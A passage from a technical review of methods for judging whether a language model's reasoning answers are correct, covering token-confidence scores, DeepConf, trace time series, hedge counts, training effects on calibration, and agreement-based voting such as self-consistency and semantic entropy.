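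Position bins keep more of the trace's shape. They divide the trace into a fixed number of parts by relative position, so traces of 500 and 5,000 tokens both give, say, ten averages. Fitting a straight line through the token scores adds a slope, which shows whether confidence rises or falls, and a goodness of fit (r²), which shows how steadily. Yu and colleagues use a profile made up of such numbers as the passive part of their method. The drawback is that turning a profile into one score usually requires a classifier trained on labelled answers.

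### DeepConf

DeepConf is the best-known method that uses these local averages. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Deep Think with Confidence* to improve voting among many traces while using less computation. They call top-k self-certainty "token confidence", and their implementation requests 20 candidates per position.

The offline version works on finished traces:

1. Generate many complete traces for a question, for example 512.
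2. Compute self-certainty at every position and reduce it to one number C per trace. The options include the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, the least confident window of 2,048 tokens, and the mean of the least confident 10 percent of windows.
3. Keep only the traces with the highest C, either the top 10 percent or the top 90 percent.
4. For each answer, add up C over the remaining traces that reached it, and return the answer with the largest total.

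The online version stops weak traces before they finish:

1. Generate 16 complete traces and find the least confident window of each.
2. Set a threshold from these 16 values. DeepConf-low, the strict version, sets it so that about the top 10 percent would pass. DeepConf-high sets it so that about 90 percent would.
3. Generate more traces, and stop each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
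4. After each trace, compute the leading answer's share of the total confidence. Stop when the share reaches 0.95 or the number of traces reaches the budget.

Fu and colleagues tested five open models on mathematics competitions and science questions. The table compares DeepConf-low with an ordinary majority vote, both with a budget of 512 traces. HMMT and BRUMO are student mathematics competitions.

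| Model and test | Majority vote, accuracy | DeepConf-low, accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 52.7% |

DeepConf-high was safer but saved less. It used 16 to 59 percent fewer tokens than the majority vote, with accuracy almost unchanged.

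The best-known result is 99.9 percent on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, against 97.0 percent for the majority vote. This result is offline, so it required all 512 complete traces. The online run reached 97.9 percent with an 84.7 percent reduction in generated tokens. AIME has 30 problems, so the offline gain of 2.9 points is less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but every run drew its traces from the same pool of 4,096 per problem. Averaging reduces the variation due to which traces were drawn, but does not address the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

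DeepConf saves tokens both by stopping traces with low token confidence and by ending the vote at 95 percent consensus. An operator could apply a similar consensus rule to an ordinary vote without token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak traces reduced token use by 30 percent under DeepConf-low and about 3 percent under DeepConf-high. Adding the consensus rule raised these savings to 67 and 56 percent, respectively. Stopping weak traces accounted for a larger share of the saving for DeepSeek-8B under DeepConf-low, where it reduced token use by 57 percent and the consensus rule raised the total to 78 percent.

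Offline, the improvement in accuracy came from discarding traces, not from weighting them. Over 23 combinations of model and test, the majority vote averaged 83.0 percent, with or without weighting by mean confidence. Keeping only the 10 percent of traces with the highest confidence gave 83.9 percent when confidence was averaged over the whole trace, 84.4 when it was measured on the least confident window, and 84.5 when it was measured on the last 2,048 tokens. Selecting traces by confidence in their first 10 percent lowered accuracy to 81.9 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore plans.

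Strict filtering can also greatly reduce accuracy. Keeping only the top 10 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces by mean confidence reduced its accuracy on HMMT from 92.9 to 80.3 percent. When traces were ranked by their least confident window instead, the same filter lowered accuracy in eight of 20 combinations. Fu and colleagues attribute these losses to cases where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

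### Better votes and better rankings

A confidence score that makes voting more accurate may not help a user decide which answers to trust. DeepConf compares traces only with others for the same question, and it sets a new threshold for each question. Someone who wants to reject doubtful answers needs a score that means the same thing across questions. A threshold of C = 15 might pass every trace for an easy question and none for a hard one, even if the hard question's best traces are right.

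Nor does a good ranking guarantee a better vote, since several wrong traces can still outvote a right one that has a higher score.

Kang and colleagues found that returning the response with the highest self-certainty did worse than a majority vote, averaging 52.7 percent accuracy over four datasets against 56.2. They then combined the two methods by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes to the response at rank r. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p in effect selects the top-ranked response. The best setting averaged 56.5 percent, slightly better than the majority vote. Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty did much worse, because an average ignores how many responses support an answer. On one mathematics dataset with 64 responses, it scored 32.9 percent against 63.4 for the majority vote.

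Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. After correction for the number of comparisons, none beat an ordinary majority vote. The weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases. This doesn't refute DeepConf, because Althoubi used only eight traces per question, and the top 10 percent of eight is less than one trace. The result matches the finding of Fu and colleagues that weighting without filtering adds almost nothing.

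High confidence doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even when the answer is right. Pathak and colleagues took 16 traces per question from nine models and had a language model grade the reasoning from 0 to 100. For one DeepSeek model, the average grade rose from 85.7 among the most confident half of traces to 88.5 among the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the average fell from 81.5 to 69.7, although 79.3 percent of the answers in the most confident tenth were correct, slightly more than for the DeepSeek model. Someone who plans to use the reasoning as well as the answer therefore has to check the reasoning separately.

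### The trace as a time series

Averaging the token scores discards their order. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, preserve that order by treating each trace as a time series. They measured three kinds of uncertainty at every position, two aleatoric and one epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the task itself that more training would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

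- Committal aleatoric uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. It is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.
- Distributional aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy over the full vocabulary. A near tie between two tokens has almost the maximum committal uncertainty but fairly low entropy, because only two tokens are in contention.
- Epistemic uncertainty is approximated by ‖∇p‖², the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters. The gradient describes how much p would change if the parameters changed slightly. A large value suggests that training has not settled the prediction.

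They computed all three kinds in two channels, which gave six time series per trace. The trace channel measures uncertainty about the next token, and the answer channel measures how uncertain the model was, at each earlier position, about the final answer it eventually gave. The researchers summarised each series by its mean over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, plus the slope and r² of a fitted line. They then trained a classifier on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

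Grünefeld and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the simpler of their two classifiers had an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807, against 0.491 to 0.728 for plain self-certainty. Results varied much more on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. AUROC was 0.799 for the largest model but 0.550 and 0.519 for two of the smaller ones, barely better than guessing. Part of the classifier's advantage over self-certainty may come from training on labelled answers to the same dataset, since self-certainty used no labels.

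Computing the full profile doesn't require generating any text, but it takes a lot of computation because the epistemic series require a backward pass through the model at every position and the answer channel requires another forward and backward pass. The entropy series of the trace channel needs far less computation, and alone it had an AUROC between 0.684 and 0.788 on GSM8K. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of the full profile's for two of the five models and 0.07 to 0.08 lower for the other three.

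Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and in most series their uncertainty fell less as the trace went on. The exception was epistemic uncertainty about the final answer, which was lower for wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a model taking poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles its training data. They acknowledge that this interpretation depends on approximations they can't strictly verify.

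Grünefeld and colleagues also found an AUROC of up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens, which suggests that a system could abandon a bad trace early. But many school word problems take only a few hundred tokens to solve, so 300 tokens may cover much of the trace. The result also seems to conflict with the weak performance of early tokens in DeepConf. This is probably because they generated one trace per question, so their AUROC compares answers to different questions, whereas DeepConf chooses among traces for the same question. Zhou and colleagues found that information about a question's difficulty appears early, while the weaker information about whether a particular response is right is concentrated near the end.

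Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested how well the confidence curve alone predicts whether a trace is correct. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the last 2,048 self-certainty values of each trace, without giving it the question, the reasoning text or the answer. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated the training and test data, writing 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark. All traces for a question went into the same split, so the network was never tested on a question whose traces it had trained on.

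NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than the plain average of the tail at every length tested, from 4 to 2,048 tokens. A 64-token window generally became more informative as the researchers moved it towards the end of the traces. On ReClor, a multiple-choice benchmark with plausible wrong options, both methods were only modestly above chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

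NeuralConf's better ranking barely improved voting accuracy, which rose from 93.3 to 94.1 percent on GSM8K, from 94.7 to 94.9 on harder mathematics and from 81.7 to 82.4 on science and mathematics exams. With 300 test questions per benchmark, the largest gain is about two questions. Part of the network's ranking ability may come from recognising easy questions, which can't help a vote among traces for one question. Strict filtering by the tail average reduced exam accuracy from 81.7 to 74.7 percent. It kept the top 10 percent of 128 traces, which is only about 13, compared with 51 in the DeepConf experiments.

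### Trace length and hedging words

Two other signals can be computed from the text of the trace, without token probabilities. One is the trace's length. In *U-Space*, length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost matching a trained method (0.688) and one point below a method that needed five model passes. After the researchers controlled for length, its AUROC fell to 0.524, and several of the other scores also fell.

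The other signal is the wording. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify", and compute

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/3 = 2, and a higher ratio means more doubt. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then checks the doubtful step. Models use different phrases, so the method builds a word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right. The full SelfDoubt score puts the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and adds them, so the prompt has to ask for a confidence number.

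Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. SelfDoubt had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.751 for the ratio alone, 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.696 for length. Semantic entropy, which used ten samples per question, scored 0.741. Length combined with stated confidence scored 0.775, which was not statistically significantly different from SelfDoubt.

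The most practical finding is that answers from traces with no hedges were right 96.1 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent overall. These traces made up a quarter of the total, but their share ranged from 53 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose service returned only compressed summaries of the reasoning. Only seven Gemini traces had no hedges, and three of their answers were wrong. A rule that accepts every answer from an unhedged trace therefore needs testing on each model before use.

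The researchers reviewed the 54 unhedged answers graded as wrong and concluded that only eight were real errors, which would raise accuracy to 99.4 percent. They did not apply this review to answers graded as correct, so it could only raise the figure. Short traces also have fewer chances to contain a hedge, and hedge counts lost their predictive power in Althoubi's data once he controlled for length. Dividing the hedge count by the number of checks may reduce this problem, but it cannot affect the unhedged group, where the ratio is always zero.

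## What token confidence measures besides correctness

A low next-token probability can reflect a free choice between two synonyms instead of doubt about the answer. Other tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain for reasons unrelated to the answer. The scores described so far combine all of these effects.

### Spelling, layout and wording

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 6.6 billion tokens from 660,480 responses by the characters in each token. The table below gives averages across all five of their models. Its last column is the geometric mean of the top candidate's probability.

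| Token type | Logit gap | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.6 | 0.77 |
| Punctuation and layout | 18.5 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical symbols | 19.6 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 23.1 | 0.98 |

At these averages, the mean logit gap is 15.5 for a trace with 90 percent words and 10 percent digits, and 17.2 for one with 70 percent words and 30 percent digits. The second trace gets a higher confidence score only because it contains more arithmetic.

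Spelling also affects token confidence. Many words take several tokens, and the later ones are mostly predictable from the first. In two-token words, the average logit gap was 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second.

A tester can detect this fault by computing the average score for each token type and checking whether the trace score rises with the share of digits. Removing the tokens that cause the problem helps little. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the first piece of each word or number, AUROC among responses to the same question rose by at most 0.003 on average, and it improved in only six to eight of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the score. Leaving out digits raised it by 0.005 to 0.008. Giving words, layout, symbols and digits equal weight worked somewhat better, raising AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02 for four of the five models and lowering it slightly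 for the other.

Format can also distort the probability of a short answer. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question puts 0.45 on "B", 0.15 on "A" and the remaining 0.40 on other ways to begin, such as "The" or a line break. The 0.45 then partly reflects uncertainty about how to begin the answer. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide by the total probability of all valid answers, which here gives 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. For open-ended questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and normalize the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Over seven tasks, this raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B from 0.538 to 0.748. It made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B (0.791 to 0.792), presumably because that model already put little probability on anything but the valid answers.

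A more serious possibility is that token confidence mostly measures how fluent each sentence is. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by sampling ten responses per question from three models and choosing the one with the highest confidence. They then recomputed the confidence scores in ways that broke the links between reasoning steps. If the scores depended on whether each step follows from the last, this change should have made the choices much worse.

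| How they computed the scores | Accuracy of the chosen responses |
|---|---|
| Normally | 38.7% |
| Each step without the earlier steps | 37.3% |
| Each step without the earlier steps or the question | 36.6% |
| Steps in random order | 38.3% |
| With a much smaller model | 35.3% |

These figures are averages over the three models and five benchmarks in Kim and Kim's tables. The losses are mostly small, though larger than the "less than 1%" in their introduction. Some are large. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 52.0 to 32.8 percent when the smaller model scored Qwen3-8B's responses.

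The experiment suggests that much of token confidence's usefulness for choosing a response comes from local features of the text. The experiment is less informative where token confidence was of little use even before the steps were shuffled. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi-3.5-mini's chosen responses were right 21.7 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, and shuffling the steps raised this to 27.8 percent. Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score designed to isolate the dependence between steps. It chose better responses than the existing scores, and its choices got worse when Kim and Kim disrupted the reasoning.

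### Difficulty of the question

Even when token confidence is related to correctness, it mostly reflects differences between questions rather than between responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues measured this on two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, with 512 responses per question from each model. They used the concordance index to measure how well confidence ranks questions, and AUROC to measure how well it ranks responses to the same question. On both metrics, a score that ranks no better than chance gets 0.5.

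| Score, averaged over the whole trace | Ranking questions | Ranking responses to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Self-certainty | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Entropy | 0.664 | 0.532 |
| Top candidate's log-probability | 0.659 | 0.528 |

The scores ranked questions better than they ranked responses in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are relatively easy to tell apart. Excluding those questions lowered the logit gap's figure for ranking questions from 0.740 to 0.666. This was still 0.051 higher than its figure for ranking responses, but that difference was within the range of chance.

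An ordinary AUROC hides the weakness. With all responses in a dataset pooled, the logit gap had an average AUROC of 0.799, but 99 percent of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions. In pairs from the same question, the right response scored higher only 58 percent of the time.

Measuring confidence at other positions in the trace helps somewhat. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as the whole trace (0.723 against 0.740), but they ranked responses to the same question no better than chance (0.500). The last 1,000 tokens ranked those responses better (0.626), and the last 5 percent of the trace did better still (0.651). Removing the answer tokens from the last 1,000 barely changed the result (0.628), so the improvement doesn't come just from the ending containing the answer. The advantage holds on average, but for the larger Gemma 4 model, the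 last 1,000 tokens did worse than the whole trace.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to design a voting scheme called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling, or TACS:

1. Choose a confidence threshold for each model, using a separate set of competition problems.
2. Sample complete traces for a question, and count those whose average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches the threshold.
3. Stop when 32 traces have qualified, or after 256 traces in total. Hard questions tend to have less confident openings, so they get more traces.
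4. Rank all the traces with valid answers, including those that did not qualify, by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
5. Give the least confident trace one vote, the next two votes and so on, and return the answer with the most votes.

They simulated the scheme by drawing from 1,024 stored responses per question.

| Sampling | Voting | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 traces | Majority | 78.71% | 100% |
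| 256 traces | Weighted by late confidence | 79.71% | 100% |
| 32 traces | Majority | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Set by early confidence | Majority | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early confidence | Weighted by late confidence | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full scheme was more accurate than a majority vote over 256 traces, 79.54 against 78.71 percent, and used 17.6 percent as many tokens. But most of the saving comes from the fact that a majority vote is nearly as accurate with far fewer traces. With a fixed 32 traces, it reached 78.27 percent using 12.5 percent as many tokens as with 256. Setting the number of traces by early confidence, still with a majority vote, added only 0.17 points to that and used 41 percent more tokens. The late weighting added another 1.10 points without generating any more tokens, so it is the more useful half of the scheme. Late weighting of a fixed 32 traces might achieve most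 of the gain with fewer tokens, but the published comparison does not include it.

The weighting improved accuracy for four of the five models. Althoubi, by contrast, found that confidence weights do not improve votes, but he used eight traces per question, whereas TACS used at least 32.

### Committed failures and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most informative part of a trace depends on how the model goes wrong. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the uncertainty of later tokens is mostly noise. Under persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, so each later part of the trace adds evidence.

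The researchers took one response per question and computed five quantities at each token position: the entropy, the margin, the top candidate's log-probability, the number of candidates needed to cover 90 percent of the probability, and the share of candidates nearly tied with the top one. A simple classifier used the mean and maximum of each quantity to predict whether the answer was wrong. They ran the classifier on the full trace and on shorter windows, from the first 128 tokens up to the first 2,048, and compared how well it detected wrong answers in each case, measured by PR-AUC.

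Of 23 model and dataset combinations, 14 showed the committed pattern, in which some early window gave a higher PR-AUC than the full trace. For Gemma4-31B on programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the full trace. The other nine showed persistent uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full trace.

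In committed cases, the best early window beat the full trace by only a small margin, a pooled average of 0.013 (95 percent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020), and most of the individual intervals included zero. Thoria and colleagues report that the difference was positive in all 14 committed cases, as predicted, but this test is partly circular because a positive difference was one of the criteria for calling a case committed. They also picked the best of up to six early windows each time, which favours the early windows even if all windows are equally good.

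The success of early windows and the early signal that Grünefeld and colleagues found may instead reflect question difficulty. With one response per question, a classifier can predict failure from an early window by recognising hard questions, even if the model has not committed to anything. Repeating the analysis with several responses per question would distinguish these explanations. The two labels also describe a model on a dataset, so they do not identify which kind of failure produced a particular wrong answer.

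Some models keep writing after they answer, and the amount they write can be related to whether they were right. A confidence score over the full trace then partly measures length. Thoria and colleagues removed everything after the final answer before computing their confidence signals. They also tested whether a confident first trace could justify skipping repeated sampling on GPQA-Diamond. With the extra text removed, they could skip the most confident 30 percent of questions for Gemma4-31B without missing any of the 20 failures that repeated sampling had found. When they left the text in, skipping the most confident 20 percent missed seven of those failures. A tester can check for this problem by computing the score with and without the text after the answer.

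Single-trace signals were still much weaker than agreement at detecting wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond with three models, their PR-AUC was about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for agreement among 15 traces. Adding the token signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 across the three models, but with only 198 questions, each gain could be due to chance. If the traces and their token probabilities are already stored, trying the combination requires no further generation.

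### Confidence after the reasoning has stated the answer

Once a model has stated an answer in its reasoning, writing it again as the final answer is little more than copying. A high token probability on the final answer therefore shows only that it matches the reasoning.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning. They studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by comparing responses with and without written reasoning. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems. The reasoning-trained version is a separate variant of the same base model.

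| Condition | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Reasoning-trained version | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Accuracy here is for a single response, and agreement is among ten responses. As the model reasoned more, its answers improved, but their probabilities became useless for ranking them. Agreement became better for ranking, though not on every task. On a set of pet photographs, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, prompting the model to reason lowered the ranking quality of agreement from 0.525 to 0.264 and that of answer probability from 0.710 to 0.231.

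Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, using only questions where the model's reasoning contained its final answer. They masked every mention of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed its probability. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that stating the answer causes much of the problem. The control was harder to interpret on the mathematics problems, where masking random tokens clearly worsened the ranking, perhaps because it damaged the calculation.

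Trace length does not explain the result, since longer traces went with lower confidence. But the more often a trace mentioned its answer, the higher the answer's probability was, even among wrong answers. Someone checking a text-only model can look for the same pattern, or compare the answer's probability with and without the reasoning, separately for right and wrong answers. If the probability rises about equally for both, the increase does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Masking the answer where it appears in the trace is a possible remedy when the answer is a distinctive word or number and the operator can run the edited trace through the model. The model has to process the trace a second time but does not have to generate new text.

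Zhou and colleagues found that answer tokens are often the best place to compare responses to the same question, though these tokens were only modestly informative, with an average AUROC of 0.633. For ranking different questions, they did worse than the reasoning or the closing summary. This is consistent with the results of Welch and colleagues, who ranked answers to different questions. Someone deciding which questions to send to an expert should therefore avoid relying on the answer tokens alone.

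### How training sharpens the probabilities

Token probabilities also depend on training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose answer A is right in 70 percent of cases that look the same to the model, and B in the other 30 percent. If the model assigns probability p to A and 1 − p to B, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at the calibrated value, p = 0.7.

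Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, instead rewards each response that a program marks as correct. The average reward is now 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, when the model always answers A, even though A is wrong 30 percent of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that a model can maximise this kind of reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. Any mixture of correct responses would earn just as much, so the reward allows this collapse but doesn't require it. They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE due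 to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate.

Preference training, which uses human judgements of which response is better, can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises two explanations from earlier work. The reward models that stand in for human judges often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right, and the trained model may learn to ignore alternatives that could be correct. Thoria and colleagues cite Yang, Li and Holtzman's finding that alignment training reduces the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five.

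Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data, starting from the released Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on selected responses, GRPO uses rewards, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse responses. They averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
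| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO damage confidence, but in the table only DPO lowered AUROC. Both methods reduced ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair confidence afterward. The improvement may be smaller on other tasks, because the training data came from the same seven tasks as the test data.

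When most confidence scores are near 0 or 1, the easiest sign to spot is that changing the threshold has almost no effect. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25 to just 31 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2 to 84 percent, so an operator could choose almost any lookup rate in between.

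The released Qwen3-4B's confidence separated correct from wrong answers reasonably well (AUROC 0.806), so rescaling it on labelled answers could correct much of the model's miscalibration without retraining. Rescaling could not fix the reasoning-trained vision model's answer probabilities, because they ranked correct and wrong answers almost at random.

Developers can also train models to be calibrated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty when the model's stated confidence does not match the outcome. Ma and colleagues found that such combined rewards improve calibration but reduce accuracy. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so the two goals conflict. Their method, DCPO, has the model state a confidence after its reasoning and rewards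 the reasoning and the confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. But DCPO applies the calibration reward only to the stated confidence and still rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness alone, so scores computed from those tokens can remain overconfident.

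## Sampling several complete traces and measuring agreement

Measuring agreement requires no token probabilities, so it works with any service that returns text. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Set the temperature above zero so that the traces can differ. Published tests mostly use values between 0.5 and 1.
2. Send the same prompt K times in separate runs, and let each trace continue to its answer.
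3. Extract the final answer from each trace, and record how many traces have none.
4. Merge answers that mean the same, such as "408", "408.0" and "four hundred and eight".
5. Count the votes. The vote share is the number of votes for the most common answer divided by K. The entropy is −Σ s log s, where s is the share of each distinct answer.

Suppose eight traces for 17 × 24 give 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once. The vote share is 5/8, or 0.625. The entropy is −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.125 ln 0.125), or 0.90 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). Entropy is 0 when all eight answers agree and 2.08 when all eight differ. Unlike the vote share, entropy depends on how the wrong answers are split. If all three wrong answers had been 398, the share would still be 0.625, but the entropy would be 0.66.

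With eight traces, these numbers are rough. The standard error of a share s is √(s(1 − s)/K), which is 0.17 for five votes out of eight, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.86. The winner's share also tends to be too high, because the same votes both pick the winner and measure its support. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the winner of eight votes has an average share of 0.64, which is about five votes.

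Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this vote to get better answers. They argued that a hard problem can usually be solved correctly in several ways, all giving the same answer, while faulty reasoning tends to give different answers. They sampled 40 traces per question and returned the most common answer. For PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the trace's average token probability gave a similar result, 74.1 percent, because the weights were nearly equal.

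Wang and colleagues arrived at the confidence score as a by-product. They noticed that accuracy on GSM8K rose with agreement between samples, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Answers in free text

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are numbers or option letters. But eight correct answers written as sentences may all be worded differently, so counting identical strings would show no agreement. Semantic entropy, developed by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning before measuring agreement.

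1. Sample several answers, for example ten. If the model reasons before answering, keep only the final answers.
2. Compare two answers with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Put the answers in the same group only if each follows from the other.
3. Continue until every answer has a group.
4. Give each group C a probability p(C). This can be the combined probability of its answers, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1, or simply the group's share of the samples.
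5. Compute −Σ p(C) log p(C).

Suppose ten replies about a composer's birthplace are all worded differently. As ten separate answers, they have an entropy of 2.30. If seven mean Vienna, two mean Salzburg and one means Graz, the semantic entropy is only 0.80. However, the entailment test can be too strict. "Vienna, in 1797" entails "Vienna", but "Vienna" does not entail the date, so the two replies land in different groups and raise the entropy even though they name the same city.

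SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to longer text such as a short biography. The user keeps one main response, samples several more, and checks each sentence of the main response against every sample. If four of five samples don't support a sentence about the person's university degree, that sentence gets an inconsistency score of 0.8.

Simpler versions only count words. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework of the same kind, includes a module that estimates the probability of a token t as (count(t) + 1) / (N + V), where N is the total number of tokens in the main response and the samples, and V is the number of distinct tokens. If N is 200 and V is 80, a name that appears once gets 0.7 percent and a name that appears nine times gets 3.6 percent. A name that appears only in the main response therefore looks suspicious.

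These methods work well for errors that vary between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues had claimed only to detect confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers, so the second result falls outside their claim. SelfCheckGPT has the same limit, since a false sentence passes if all the samples repeat it.

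Lin and colleagues describe both methods as part of a mature set of tools for single questions. They argue that agents, which act over many steps, need a score during the run, because a score on the final output comes too late to stop an early error from spreading.

### How many traces to sample

A vote share over K traces moves in steps of 1/K, so with two traces it can only be 0.5 or 1. With few traces, they can also easily all agree by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.7, three traces will all return it 34 percent of the time, and eight traces 6 percent.

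In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured the AUROC of the vote share for three reasoning models on 17 tasks.

| Subject area | 2 traces | 5 traces | 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities and other | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Going from two traces to five raised average AUROC by about 0.06, and going from five to eight added another 0.02 to 0.03. In some cases, extra traces hardly helped. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, AUROC rose only from 0.570 with two traces to 0.597 with eight. Averaging the vote share with the model's stated confidence helped more than adding traces did. For accuracy alone, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten traces, which captured most of the gain in their tests.

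An operator can stop sampling traces once the vote is settled. With a maximum of eight traces, this happens when one answer has five votes, because the remaining traces cannot overturn it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a rule that stops at consensus, using stored sets of 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The rule used 19.8 answers on average, and the majority answer was wrong in 60.3 percent of cases, the same rate as with all 50.

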